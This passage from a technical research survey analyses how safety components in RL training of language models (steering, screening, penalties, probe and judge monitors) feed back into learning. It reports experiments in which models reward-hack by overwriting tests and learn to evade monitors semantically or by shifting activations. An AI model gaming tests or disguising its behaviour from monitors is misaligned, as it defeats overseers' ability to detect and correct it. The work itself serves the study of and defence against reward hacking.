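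Mixing fixed reference data into every round can stop this compounding. In the threefold example, suppose the behaviour appears in 1% of the reference data. Its rate then settles at 2.6% if altered rollouts make up a quarter of each round's data, and at 26% if they make up half. The turning point is an altered share of one third, which exactly offsets the tripling of a rare behaviour.

The reweighting may itself change in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without reference data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and tastes shift to match it. With enough reference data, the loop converges to the same point from any start. But their bound on how much one round of curation can magnify the difference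 between two models is never below 6, so an argument that relies on it needs more than five-sixths reference data, even if users choose almost at random.

### Language models retrained on their own output

In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested repeated imitation in language models. In their main task, a model continues news articles. The first training set contains 3,000 human-written continuations from right-leaning outlets and 2,000 from left-leaning ones. The trained model then writes 5,000 continuations to train the next model, and the process repeats for three generations. Wang and colleagues lowered the share of left-leaning prompts from 40% to 22% during this process to simulate users who leave when a model serves them badly.

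Bias was measured as the share of continuations that a classifier labeled right-leaning, on 1,000 test articles split evenly between left- and right-leaning. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which was either fine-tuned further each round or retrained from the base model. The comparison runs used human text in place of the model's output, with the same falling share of left-leaning articles.

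| Training data | Method | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | Continued fine-tuning | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Human text | Continued fine-tuning | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Model's output | Retraining from base | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human text | Retraining from base | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

When the training text was human-written, the falling share of left-leaning articles raised bias by only 4 to 5 points, so most of the 15-point rise under continued fine-tuning came from training on the model's own output. The simple drift model doesn't predict this, because a loop with no component in the direction of the bias should stay where it is on average. Real fine-tuning evidently doesn't reproduce its data exactly, and the errors here leaned in one direction. Retraining from the base model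 may have limited the rise because each generation started from the same point.

The three steps under continued fine-tuning were 0.31, 0.22 and 0.15 in log-odds, so the drift was slowing. With Llama-2-7B, they were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.27. Three generations are too few to tell whether such a loop levels off.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the simulated feedback speeds up the growth of this bias, but one of their controls casts doubt on that. Llama-2-7B's bias rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when the share of left-leaning prompts fell, and to 70.6% when they reused the same prompts every round. But it reached 74.6% with fresh prompts and a constant share, so the fresh prompts may explain the difference, rather than the falling share. When left-leaning prompts started at 20% instead of 40%, the falling share did produce the highest final bias, 69.3% compared with 67.8% for the constant share.

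Two other tasks produced different kinds of bias. A model trained on a growing share of factual questions increasingly favoured uncreative answers. In mathematics, the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems shrank, but overall accuracy also fell, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

Keeping all earlier data in the training set slowed the rise in news bias but did not reverse it. The most effective remedy for that task was to generate at least four candidates per prompt, select those that scored well on fluency and similarity to the original article, and take more samples from left-leaning prompts. In the drift model, this adds a component to generation that pushes in the opposite direction.

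The feedback in this loop changes the mix of prompts, whereas steering and filters in on-policy RL change the text the model writes. The mix follows a preset schedule, so a more biased model doesn't receive a more skewed set of prompts in the next round. The models in the main experiments also learn by imitating their data and receive no reward.

Wang and colleagues also tested a variant that compares outputs, direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They ranked the answers by fluency alone. Under continued fine-tuning with a falling share of left-leaning prompts, bias fell from 63.1% to 61.3%, although the ranking did not penalize it. With reused prompts, bias rose slightly, to 64.6%. This is a single task, but it suggests that a learner that compares outputs can avoid the drift seen in one that imitates them. A short derivation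 shows when this happens for policy gradients.

### How a mean baseline removes imitation

Suppose the component multiplies the probability of each complete rollout y by a factor w(y) that doesn't depend on the weights. The sampler is then

q_θ(y) = w(y)·π_θ(y)/Z,

where Z rescales the total to 1. Let s(y) = ∇ log π_θ(y), the direction in weight space that makes y more likely. The trainer ignores the component and averages (R(y) − b)·s(y) over the sampler's rollouts, where b is a baseline.

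1. Since w doesn't depend on the weights, ∇ log q_θ(y) = s(y) − ∇ log Z.
2. The gradient of a distribution's log-probability averages to zero over its own outputs. The average of s(y) over the sampler's rollouts, E_q[s], must therefore equal ∇ log Z.
3. The sampler's expected reward is J_q = E_q[R]. Its gradient is E_q[R·(s − E_q[s])], which is the same as E_q[(R − R̄)·s], where R̄ is the sampler's mean reward.
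4. The trainer's average update is therefore

E_q[(R − b)·s] = ∇J_q + (R̄ − b)·E_q[s].

The last term is a multiple of E_q[s], the direction an imitating learner would follow. A baseline equal to the mean reward removes this term. The remainder is the gradient of the expected reward of the policy and the component together, even though the trainer never accounted for the component.

GRPO's group mean estimates this baseline. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) proves the statistical fact behind this result, that subtracting the group mean turns the update into an estimate of the covariance between R and s under the sampler. The mean includes each rollout's own reward, which shrinks the average update to 15/16 of the covariance in a group of 16 but doesn't change its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives some groups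 more weight than others and makes the match only approximate.

A constant baseline doesn't bias ordinary on-policy training, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which analyses truncated importance weights, warns that it can change the average update off-policy. This is because, in the formula, a baseline below R̄ makes the learner imitate the sampler, and one above R̄ pushes it away from the sampler. Some imitation can be useful. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that a constant shift in the baseline can make a learner more cautious about outputs that its data cover poorly.

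Cao and colleagues study a sampler that is a separate policy and doesn't change with the learner, which is an important difference from the derivation. They prove that, for a broad class of updates, the learner can stay at the best policy only if the trainer weights whole rollouts by their probability ratios or combines a drift penalty with the right baseline.

The example with a single behaviour shows what the baseline changes. Let v be the sampler's rate of the behaviour, and let R₁ and R₀ be the mean rewards with and without it. The gradient of J_q with respect to the policy's log-odds is

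v(1 − v)·(R₁ − R₀).

If the behaviour has no effect on reward, the threefold boost that took the imitating learner to 71% now causes no drift on average. If the behaviour earns more reward, the boost speeds up learning. When the policy produces the behaviour 1% of the time, the gradient is 2.9 times what it would be without the boost.

Suppressing a rewarded hack slows learning but doesn't change its direction, so the policy still learns to cheat. Cutting the odds of cheating to a third makes this learning about three times slower at first. The policy would also cheat more often without suppression than it does in the rollouts. By the time the suppressed system cheats 10% of the time, the policy alone would cheat 25% of the time.

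In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately use the gap between sampler and learner to teach a model behaviours such as expressing confidence or giving expert-level explanations. They steer the rollouts in a group at different strengths, for example from −0.3 to 0.3, and apply the GRPO update to the unsteered policy. They assume in their analysis that positive and negative steering average out to the unsteered policy, which makes the imitation term zero for any baseline. The policy learns the behaviour because the reward includes a bonus proportional to the steering strength. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this controlled the behaviour better than adding a reward without steering, and accuracy held steady or improved.

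### Screening and the rate of flagged rollouts

Screening sets w to 0 for flagged rollouts and 1 for the rest. As with the fixed classifier earlier, the update optimizes expected reward among the unflagged rollouts, so it does not directly push the policy to produce flagged rollouts more or less often.

Let u be the policy's probability of producing a flagged rollout. Raising the log-odds of a flagged rollout lowers the probability of every unflagged rollout y by the same proportion, so the derivative of log π_θ(y) with respect to those log-odds is −u for each survivor. If the trainer computes the mean reward after discarding flagged rollouts, the survivors' advantages sum to zero, and their gradient contributions to u cancel within every group, not just on average.

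The order of operations matters. Some trainers compute the mean over the whole group before setting the flagged rollouts' advantages to zero. Three of the 16 rollouts in the earlier invented group were cheats. If the policy's probability of cheating is 3/16, the total push on the log-odds of cheating is as follows.

| Component | Push on cheating |
|---|---|
| None | +6.75 |
| Screening, mean computed after discarding | 0 |
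| Screening, mean computed before discarding | +1.27 |
| Steering that turns the cheats into failures | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 for cheating | −0.56 |

Computing the mean reward before removing flagged rollouts makes cheating more likely, even though the update includes no cheating rollouts. The cheating rollouts raise the mean, so the remaining rollouts score below it on average. The update makes those remaining rollouts less likely, and the probability they lose goes to cheating. If flagged rollouts earned less than average, computing the mean before removing them would make them rarer.

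This has a real analogue in reasoning models, where developers often exclude responses that hit the length limit. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares several ways to do this on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With one of them, "Adv-Mask-Before", the share of truncated responses rose and overall training accuracy fell, while accuracy among the remaining responses kept rising. This can happen when the update follows only the reward of the remaining responses.

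*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a similar effect in coding models. Masking a larger share of truncated responses, by setting their advantage to zero, made outputs grow faster and settle closer to the length limit. Masking 30% of them had about the same effect on growth as masking all of them. With full masking, performance also rose quickly at first and then declined.

The flagged rate can change even without direct pressure on it, because reinforcing one rollout changes the probability of others through shared weights. Cheats that a monitor misses earn high advantages, and reinforcing them may also make the policy more likely to produce the kinds that the monitor catches. This is one way hacking could rise under screening.

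### Token-by-token changes

The derivation fails when the component acts on each token separately. For example, if it multiplies the probability of certain tokens by a fixed factor at every step, the sampler must rescale its probabilities after every prefix (the text so far) by an amount that depends on the policy's weights and the prefix. The single constant Z becomes a product of terms that differ between rollouts, so one baseline for the whole group can't cancel them.

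An invented task with two tokens shows the error. The first token leads to a reward of 1 or 0, each half the time. The second token is X or Y and has no effect on reward, so training shouldn't change the policy's preference for X. The policy picks X half the time, but the component triples the odds of X, so the sampler picks it 75% of the time.

After a good first token, however, the advantage is +0.5 whatever comes next. The update therefore reinforces what the sampler did, and the average gradient on X's log-odds is +0.0625. After a bad first token, the advantage is −0.5 and the average gradient is −0.0625. The learner therefore moves toward the component's preference when the advantage is positive and away from it when the advantage is negative.

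Han and Hu prove the general result that, without a correction, the mean baseline leaves an extra term equal to the covariance between the reward and a sum over the rollout's prefixes. For each prefix, the sum includes the token's ∇ log π_θ averaged over the sampler's choices. Their theorem is about truncated or clipped importance weights, but setting every weight to 1 gives an update that ignores the component.

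Score centering removes the extra term by subtracting the average score at each prefix. This average can be computed because it runs over the vocabulary rather than over all complete responses. For a fixed token-level component, score centering gives the same gradient as switching the component on in the update. A separate baseline for each prefix would also work if it were accurate, and PPO trains a second network to estimate one.

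A small bias of this kind may be tolerable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that classical theory guarantees improvement if the learner stays close enough to the policy that generated the data. A safety component strong enough to suppress a common behaviour may move the two too far apart for this guarantee to hold.

### Steering that depends on the weights

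With steering, the factor w = q_θ/π_θ itself depends on the weights. The gradient of the sampler's expected reward then has two parts:

∇J_q = E_q[(R − R̄)·s] + E_q[(R − R̄)·∇ log w_θ].

An update that ignores the steering, like Wu and Tang's, includes only the first part. The missing part varies between rollouts, so a constant baseline can't replace it.

A policy with two pathways to cheating shows what can go wrong. One pathway adds a to the log-odds of cheating and runs through the direction that steering removes. The other adds b and bypasses that direction. The log-odds are therefore a + b without steering and b with it. At the start, b alone gives odds of 1 to 99, and a triples them, so the policy cheats 1% of the time with steering and 2.9% without it.

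Suppose cheating earns more than honest work. The update uses the unsteered policy's probabilities, in which a and b have equal effects, so it raises both by the same amount. Raising a doesn't change the rollouts, because steering removes that pathway during generation. By the time the cheating rate in the rollouts has risen from 1% to 8.3%, a ninefold increase in odds, a's effect on the unsteered policy's odds has also grown ninefold, and that policy cheats 71% of the time.

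If the trainer also steered the policy while computing the update, only b would change, and the unsteered rate would be 21%. A developer who monitored only the steered rollouts would see 8.3% in both cases.

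## What experiments on language models show

One published experiment has the same structure as the invented two-pathway policy, in that steering blocks a direction in the sampler and the learner's update does not account for the block. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the current version of their steering paper, Wu and Tang (2026) trained both of their models for 200 GRPO steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They compared training without a safety component, suppression of the shortcut direction during generation, and two ways of using the same direction to lower rewards. One was the multiplicative discount, and the other subtracted α·max(z, 0) from the reward, where z is again a rollout's standardised shortcut score.

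### Cheating that falls and then returns

With no safety component, cheating rose, fell and rose again. In roughly the first 10 steps, many rollouts rewrote the test function but filled it with real checks, which the model's own solution failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly went back to attempting the problems. After that they returned to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with a line that printed a success message. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in both models with all five random seeds they tried. If a monitor had been running, a developer might have thought its overreaction caused the swing, so a cheating rate that falls and rebounds is weak evidence of feedback through a safety component.

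The rebound depended on how often honest attempts earned reward. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made the rebound happen earlier in both models. A monitor that wrongly discards correct solutions has much the same effect as this limit, so a monitor with many false positives could make cheating return sooner.

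The table shows the final results as percentages. Wu and Tang measured cheating on test problems where the model could overwrite the tests, and the share of problems solved where it could not overwrite them. Both reward methods used α = 2.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheating | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
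| Loophole, suppression in generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Loophole, subtracted penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Loophole, multiplicative discount | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole, no intervention | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| No loophole, suppression in generation | 5.3 | 12.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| No loophole, subtracted penalty | 4.9 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| No loophole, multiplicative discount | 2.7 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

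The multiplicative discount worked best in both models, but probably because it was a harsher penalty at the strength chosen. A successful cheat with z = 1 would earn 3.5 without a penalty. Subtraction reduces this to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 earned by an honest failure with a below-average score. The discount reduces it to −1.6 at α = 2, but only to 0.9 at α = 1, which is again more than honest failure earns. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate at α = 1 was 84.0%. The sharp fall in cheating between α = 1 and α = 2 is therefore consistent with the discount starting to work once cheating earns less than honest failure.

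Wu and Tang say they read the shortcut score at the last token of the prompt, but all the rollouts in a group share that prompt, so they would all get the same score, z would be zero, and the discount would never apply. Since the discount clearly had an effect, their code presumably reads a later token.

### Why suppression left so much cheating

Wu and Tang argue that suppression did worse because the block "does not participate in the gradient update", which leaves the weights free to route around it. The block is indeed outside the update, but including it wouldn't prevent the workaround. Cheating would still receive full reward, and the update would be concentrated entirely on pathways that the block doesn't cover, like pathway b in the two-pathway example. The reward methods differ from suppression mainly in that they reduce the reward for cheating.

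The 72.3% has two other possible explanations. The policy may have come to depend on the block, as the drones depended on their filter, so that cheating returns when the block is removed. Or the mismatched update may have strengthened the blocked pathway during training without any sign of it in the rollouts.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether suppression was on during the final test. Wu and Tang say only that it acts "during rollout generation" and then report tests of each resulting model. This suggests that it was off during the tests, but they don't say so or report results for both settings. A cheating rate of 72.3% with suppression on would be direct evidence of a detour, but if it was off, all three explanations remain possible.

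It would help to separate them if the experiment tested every model with suppression on and off, and trained a second model with suppression in the update as well as in generation.

| Explanation | Cheating, suppression on | Cheating, suppression off | Effect of adding suppression to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy routes around the block | High | High | Little |
| The policy depends on the block | Low | High | The gap between on and off remains |
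| The mismatched update strengthens the blocked pathway | Low | High | The gap shrinks |

The detour, dependence and the mismatched update could all contribute at once. In the two-pathway example, the detour is the rise in the steered cheating rate from 1% to 8.3%. When the update includes the steering, the unsteered rate is 21%, and dependence accounts for the gap between 8.3% and 21%. The mismatched update accounts for the further increase to 71%. The comparison has to use models that cheat equally often with suppression on, because the two versions may learn at different speeds.

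In the runs without a loophole, rewriting the tests earned no reward, so any extra cheating would have come from training behind the block. With suppression, cheating was higher than in the untouched run for Phi-4-mini (5.3% against 2.5%) but lower for Llama (1.0% against 1.9%). The subtracted penalty, which doesn't alter generation, produced nearly the same figures. There was therefore no clear sign that training behind the block caused a rebound by itself. The mean-baseline calculation predicts this for behaviour that doesn't affect reward, but the differences are small and the figures have no error bars.

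Zeng and colleagues did run the on/off comparison in their work on steering for exploration. Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with steering averaged 30.34% on six mathematics benchmarks with steering off and 30.85% with it on. Steering raised the score of a model never steered in training by almost as much, from 25.47% to 25.81%, so the trained policy had evidently not come to depend on it. But a quarter of that policy's training rollouts were unsteered and its updates used importance weights, and it isn't clear which of these precautions mattered, if either did.

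In another test, they reversed the steering vectors, which normally point from incorrect answers towards correct ones. A learner that imitated its altered rollouts should then have become worse at mathematics. Instead, the model reached 27.87%, above the 25.47% of ordinary GRPO but below the 30.34% it reached with the correct vectors. Random vectors did about as well as reversed ones. About half of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the rollouts in any direction and letting the learner keep the useful ones. The mean baseline and the importance weights would both help to explain this.

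A mismatch between sampler and learner can also damage training without any safety intervention. *RollVerify* (2026) includes experiments on rollouts partly generated by older versions of the policy. Discarding the samples that departed furthest from the current policy made training more stable and more accurate, and stricter cut-offs generally helped more. Discarding the oldest samples instead did not prevent "entropy explosion", the paper's term for the policy's outputs becoming increasingly random. Age was a poor guide to the size of the mismatch. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues caution that steering a group's rollouts too far apart may cause off-policy problems, even though their method relies on that contrast. Strong suppression could therefore harm a run in ways unrelated to cheating.

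### Penalties and screening

Wu and Tang adapted their test bed from *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 blog post by Aria Wong (writing as ariaw), advised by Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda. The model was Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. With the loophole open and no intervention, it found the hack after 80 to 100 training steps in every run. After 200 steps, it cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests.

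The benchmark compared penalties with screening, using monitors of different quality and three training runs for each combination. With a perfect monitor, which checks each answer against the true tests, cheating stayed at about 0% under a penalty and rose to 0.9% under screening. The models trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, for reasons that remain unclear.

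The 0.9% is small, but it is the clearest sign so far that removing every example of a behaviour from the data doesn't hold that behaviour fixed. Screening doesn't directly raise or lower the rate of flagged rollouts, so any change has to come from what the policy learns from the remaining rollouts. Here those included correct solutions that also overwrote the tests, which the monitor didn't count as cheating. These solutions earned full reward and became more common during training. Once a policy has learned to overwrite the tests while solving a problem, it is cheating whenever it does so and its solution is wrong. Penalties largely prevented this drift because they discourage cheating directly.

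When Wong made the perfect monitor worse by flipping some of its labels at random, penalties still suppressed cheating better than screening but harmed coding ability more. At equal monitor quality, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties. Under GRPO, penalizing a rollout because of a false alarm discourages all the sound code in it, whereas screening it out only wastes the rollout.

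A monitor's accuracy did not predict whether it would work. A probe (a small classifier that reads activations) was right about 80% of the time during training, yet no run penalised using it learned to cheat. With a 90%-accurate version of the perfect monitor, one run in three learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was right only about half the time but caught 85–95% of cheats. That was enough to protect against cheating when it was used for a penalty, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to cheat.

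In one failed screening run, the probe eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts. The remaining batch was so small that a few undetected cheats dominated the update. The probe's flagging had therefore changed how strongly the learner responded to the probe's mistakes. Simple models of screening leave out this form of feedback.

Inoculation prompting, which means asking the model for the hack during training and dropping the request afterwards, gave partial protection. At test time, some of the resulting models rarely cheated, while others almost always did. The prompts that protected best also reduced coding performance the most.

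Each setting had three runs, so many of these comparisons depend on a single run. Across all monitors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. Most runs ended with either no cheating or a cheating rate of 40–60%, so an average over three runs may not be close to the result of any of them.

### Ten runs per setting

According to its listing, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version of this work presented at ICLR 2026, added a second environment and found that the best interventions caused no significant increase in cheating. Wong and colleagues then ran ten seeds per setting, doubled the length of the coding runs to 400 steps, and reached less encouraging conclusions. When they penalised rollouts flagged by a probe or by a larger judge model, Qwen3-235B, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

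The probe's earlier success may have depended on its training data. Wong had trained the December probe on cheating in the same coding task, but the standard probe in the later work was trained only on examples from other domains. Wong and colleagues repeated three of the unmonitored runs with a probe trained on outputs from those runs, and the model did not learn to cheat in any of them. The probe also suppressed cheating in runs with seven new seeds, but in those runs the model partly learned to evade it.

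They distinguish two kinds of evasion. In *semantic evasion*, the policy writes cheats that the probe would have missed from the start. In *representation evasion*, the policy changes its activations so that the same text gets a lower score. To measure representation evasion, they run the same text through the current and original models and subtract the original model's probe score from the current model's. This difference, called *representation drift*, was −0.24 with the standard probe. With the specialised probe, it was zero on the repeated seeds and −0.32 on the new ones. Semantic evasion always came first, and representation drift appeared only after cheating had become common.

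Drift is one of the most useful quantities measured so far for the theory of these loops. It is how much a component's response to fixed text changes because the policy has changed, so a fixed filter would have a drift of exactly zero. Getting from drift to the sensitivity used in the convergence theorem would also require dividing by how far the policy had moved and tracing the effect on the next batch of data.

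Screening with a probe produced no representation drift, but policies still found cheats that the probe missed. Screening doesn't directly push the policy to disguise its activations, whereas under a penalty a disguised cheat gets more reward than an undisguised one. Wong and colleagues also found that drift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). In the most extreme setting, with double weight and a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers with disguised activations.

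Weak penalties also failed, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and each flag subtracts 3 from the reward. Cheating earns 3.5 when missed and 0.5 when caught, or 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success, which was typical when cheating began, earns an average of 1.55 before false alarms and 1.25 after them, so it earns more than cheating. But at a 20% success rate, where the model started on the standard problems, honest attempts and cheating earn the same on average. With a 70%-accurate monitor, honest attempts would have to succeed 60% of the time to match cheating.

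The same calculation suggests that easier problems should reduce cheating, and they did. When Wong and colleagues added enough easy problems to raise the starting success rate to 49%, 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with 100% on the standard set. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average. But the calculation assumes that a monitor's errors are random. Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of equal accuracy because their errors followed patterns that the policy could learn. When Qwen3-235B was the judge, for example, cheating answers came to include more explanatory prose and more printed test results. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the three runs Wong and colleagues examined, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had not trained against, fell by 30–34% on the same answers. Swapping one judge for another partway through training might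 therefore help less than a developer would hope.

In two further environments, Wong and colleagues lowered the monitor's threshold, made the problems easier, and used either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In a medical chat task, these changes reduced sycophancy by 22 to 23 percentage points, which removed the excess that training had caused. In a task where the model invents facts for biographies, the improved judge reduced hallucination by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. In the abstract they submitted for ICML 2026, they described reductions from 70–100% to 0%. In the November version, they claim a return to pre-training levels only for some interventions.

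### Filtering with a frozen copy

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, avoided representation evasion by design. They targeted padding, which is reasoning that a model keeps writing after it could already give the right answer. They trained a probe to recognise padding from a base model's activations, then froze both the probe and the model. During GRPO, the current policy wrote each rollout, and the frozen model processed the same text to produce the probe's input. The probe and frozen model together are therefore a fixed filter.

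On 131 programming problems, the share of answers that the probe flagged fell from 26.7% to 7.6%. GPT-4.1, which judged 100 answers from each model without seeing the probe's scores, rated 73% of the filtered model's answers free of padding, against 49% for the baseline. The probe distinguished padded from unpadded answers as well after training as it did before. Accuracy on the programming problems fell from 21.4% to 18.3% in the final test, although the best score during training was higher with the filter. The results in the other three domains were much weaker. In two of them, the baseline had almost no padding to remove (3 and 8 flagged answers out of 500), and in the third, a tool-use task, the flagged share fell only from 52.7% to 46.8%.

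Parekh and Goyal's method acts partly as a penalty, although they call it a filter. They set a flagged rollout's reward to zero, include that zero in the group's mean, and then set the rollout's advantage to zero. The zeros lower the mean, so the surviving rollouts' advantages sum to more than zero, and those rollouts gain probability at the expense of the flagged ones. In the invented group of 16, the push on cheating would be −0.33, compared with 0 under true screening and −0.56 under the penalty. Their method's success is therefore not evidence that screening alone reduces a behaviour.

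### A test for contraction

None of these experiments measured whether the loop contracts, meaning whether a round of training with the component makes two slightly different policies more alike. Most report where runs ended. Runs repeated with different seeds come closest to measuring contraction, but they start from identical weights and differ in their data. A test of contraction would apply the same procedure to policies that start from slightly different weights.

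In the December benchmark, every run learned to cheat without a monitor, but only some did with an imperfect one. This split may still reflect two stable points, as in the tanh example, where a small initial difference decides between them. But runs of fixed length would also split if the monitor only delayed the discovery of the hack by a random amount.

A direct test would work as follows.

1. Take two nearby checkpoints, such as one from a training run and a copy fine-tuned very slightly towards cheating.
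2. Measure how far apart their outputs are. One option is the root-mean-square difference in the log-probabilities they give to a fixed set of texts, both honest and cheating.
3. Train each checkpoint for one round with the component on, using the same prompts, random seeds and optimiser state.
4. Measure the gap again and divide it by the original gap.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 from the same two checkpoints with the component off.

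If a gap of 0.10 shrinks to 0.06, the factor is 0.6, which suggests that the loop contracts near these checkpoints. If the gap grows to 0.13, the factor is 1.3, which suggests that the loop expands there. A round has to last long enough to produce a visible change. Over 20 GRPO steps, a factor of 0.6 is about 0.975 per step and a factor of 1.3 is about 1.013, and neither would be detectable after a single step.

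For a steering component, researchers need to measure the gap between the two systems with steering on and with it off. Suppression can make the systems write similar text while their blocked pathways diverge, and only the measurement with steering off would reveal this.

Sampling noise inflates the measured gap between two policies. Even with shared random seeds, the policies soon choose different tokens, and after that their rollouts have little in common. Training two copies of the same checkpoint with different seeds gives an estimate of this effect. If the noise is independent, the square of the measured gap is the square of the true gap plus the square of the distance between the copies. If the copies end up 0.05 apart, a measured gap of 0.13 implies a true gap of 0.12, so the loop still expands. If they end up 0.09 apart, the same measurement implies a true gap of 0.094, so the apparent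 expansion was a slight contraction.

Ordinary learning changes the gap too. Reward can pull both policies towards the same solution, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model pulls them together whatever the component does. The gap widens sharply for a while if one policy discovers a hack slightly before the other. The runs with the component off control for these effects. A factor of 1.3 with the component on means little if the factor is 1.25 with it off. The control is imperfect because a component that hides or penalises cheating also changes how fast the policies learn.

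The choice of scale can make the gap between two policies appear to expand when it does not. As in the imitation model, a round that triples the odds of a rare behaviour under both policies nearly triples the gap in percentage points but leaves it unchanged in log-odds.

One pair of checkpoints also tests only one direction of change at one moment in training. A loop could shrink differences in coding style but amplify differences in cheating, or shrink differences early in training and amplify them just before the policy first produces a hack. The most informative pairs would therefore differ in the behaviour that the component targets and come from several points in the run.

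The test takes little compute by the standards of this research. A 200-step run in the December benchmark took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, so a 20-step round would take about 18 minutes. Training from two checkpoints, with the component on and off and five seeds per setting, would take 20 rounds, or about six hours. The five seeds from each checkpoint would also provide the noise estimate.

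## Generating rollouts from a clean model

A developer can keep a safety component from altering the training data by switching it off while rollouts are generated. The component can still act on the reward, the update or the finished model. The rollouts can come from the learner itself, with its current weights and no component, or from a frozen copy, usually of the model as it was before training. Both options keep the component out of text generation, but only the frozen copy also removes the learner's influence on its own data.

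### Current weights and frozen copies

When the current weights generate the rollouts, the distribution map is D(θ) = π_θ. The data still change whenever the weights do, as in any on-policy training, but the component no longer contributes to that change. The ordinary policy gradient is designed for this case.

When a frozen copy with distribution μ generates the rollouts, D(θ) = μ for every θ, so the sensitivity ε and the contraction factor εβ/γ are both zero. If the fit has a single best solution, one round of full retraining reaches it from any starting point, and further rounds change nothing. That solution is also the performative optimum, because the learner no longer affects the data used to measure its loss. But it minimizes loss on the frozen copy's text, not on the text the learner will produce for users.

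The drift model for imitation shows the difference. As before, wherever the component is on, it adds d to the log-odds of a behaviour, which triples the odds. The policy starts out showing the behaviour 1% of the time, and L₀ is the frozen copy's log-odds.

| Component on | Current weights: change per round | Current weights: rate after five rounds | Frozen copy: log-odds after any round | Frozen copy: rate after five rounds |
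|---|---|---|---|---|
| In generation only | +d | 71% | L₀ + d | 2.9% |
| In the fit only | −d | 0.004% | L₀ − d | 0.3% |
| In both | 0 | 1% | L₀ | 1% |
| In neither | 0 | 1% | L₀ | 1% |

Switching the component off during generation therefore doesn't stop the drift if the component stays on in the fit and the generator keeps receiving new weights. A component that cuts the odds of cheating to a third but acts only in the fit raises the cheating rate to 71% in five rounds, because the policy compensates for it in every fit. With a frozen generator, the compensation happens once and the rate stays at 2.9%. Preventative steering, which pushes a model towards an unwanted trait during the update, uses the same compensation in the opposite direction.

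A policy gradient with a mean baseline avoids this drift if the component multiplies each whole rollout's probability by a fixed factor. The earlier derivation still applies when the component is moved from the sampler to the learner. Some drift remains if the component acts token by token.

### Fixed and moving teachers

Marek and Ryabinin (2026) directly compared frozen and updated generators in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, though without a safety component. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a number puzzle, and made the sampler's weights slightly different from the learner's. The sampler never changed in the offline runs, while in the online runs it kept receiving the learner's latest weights.

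When correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers earned 0, offline training was stable, but online training was less stable than it was under either of the other two reward schemes. Training on such rewards amounts to imitating the sampler's successes. With a fixed sampler, the learner converges to a fit of those successes. But if the sampler is a slightly biased copy of the learner, each step moves the learner towards the bias and the next copy adds the same bias again, which is the compounding in the first row of the table.

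Negative rewards reversed the result. Offline training was unstable whenever some rewards were negative, while online training was most stable with group-centred rewards, which are negative for below-average answers. Marek and Ryabinin did not investigate the offline failure, but they cite a likely explanation. A frozen sampler keeps producing wrong answers that the learner has already learned to avoid, and training on them keeps lowering their log-probability without limit. In on-policy training, those answers would stop appearing. GRPO gives every below-average rollout a negative advantage, so freezing its generator without correction can replace one instability with another.

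### Importance weights

Importance weighting corrects for the gap between the generator and the learner. For any quantity f(y),

Σ π_θ(y)·f(y) = Σ μ(y)·[π_θ(y)/μ(y)]·f(y).

The left side averages f over the learner's outputs, and the right side averages f over the generator's outputs, with each term multiplied by the weight w(y) = π_θ(y)/μ(y). Setting f to A·∇ log π_θ gives the on-policy update from off-policy data. For example, if the frozen copy cheats in 1% of rollouts and the learner would cheat in 3%, each cheat has a weight of 3 and every other rollout has a weight of 0.98. The weights also stop the runaway effect of negative rewards, because a wrong answer that the learner almost never writes has a weight near zero.

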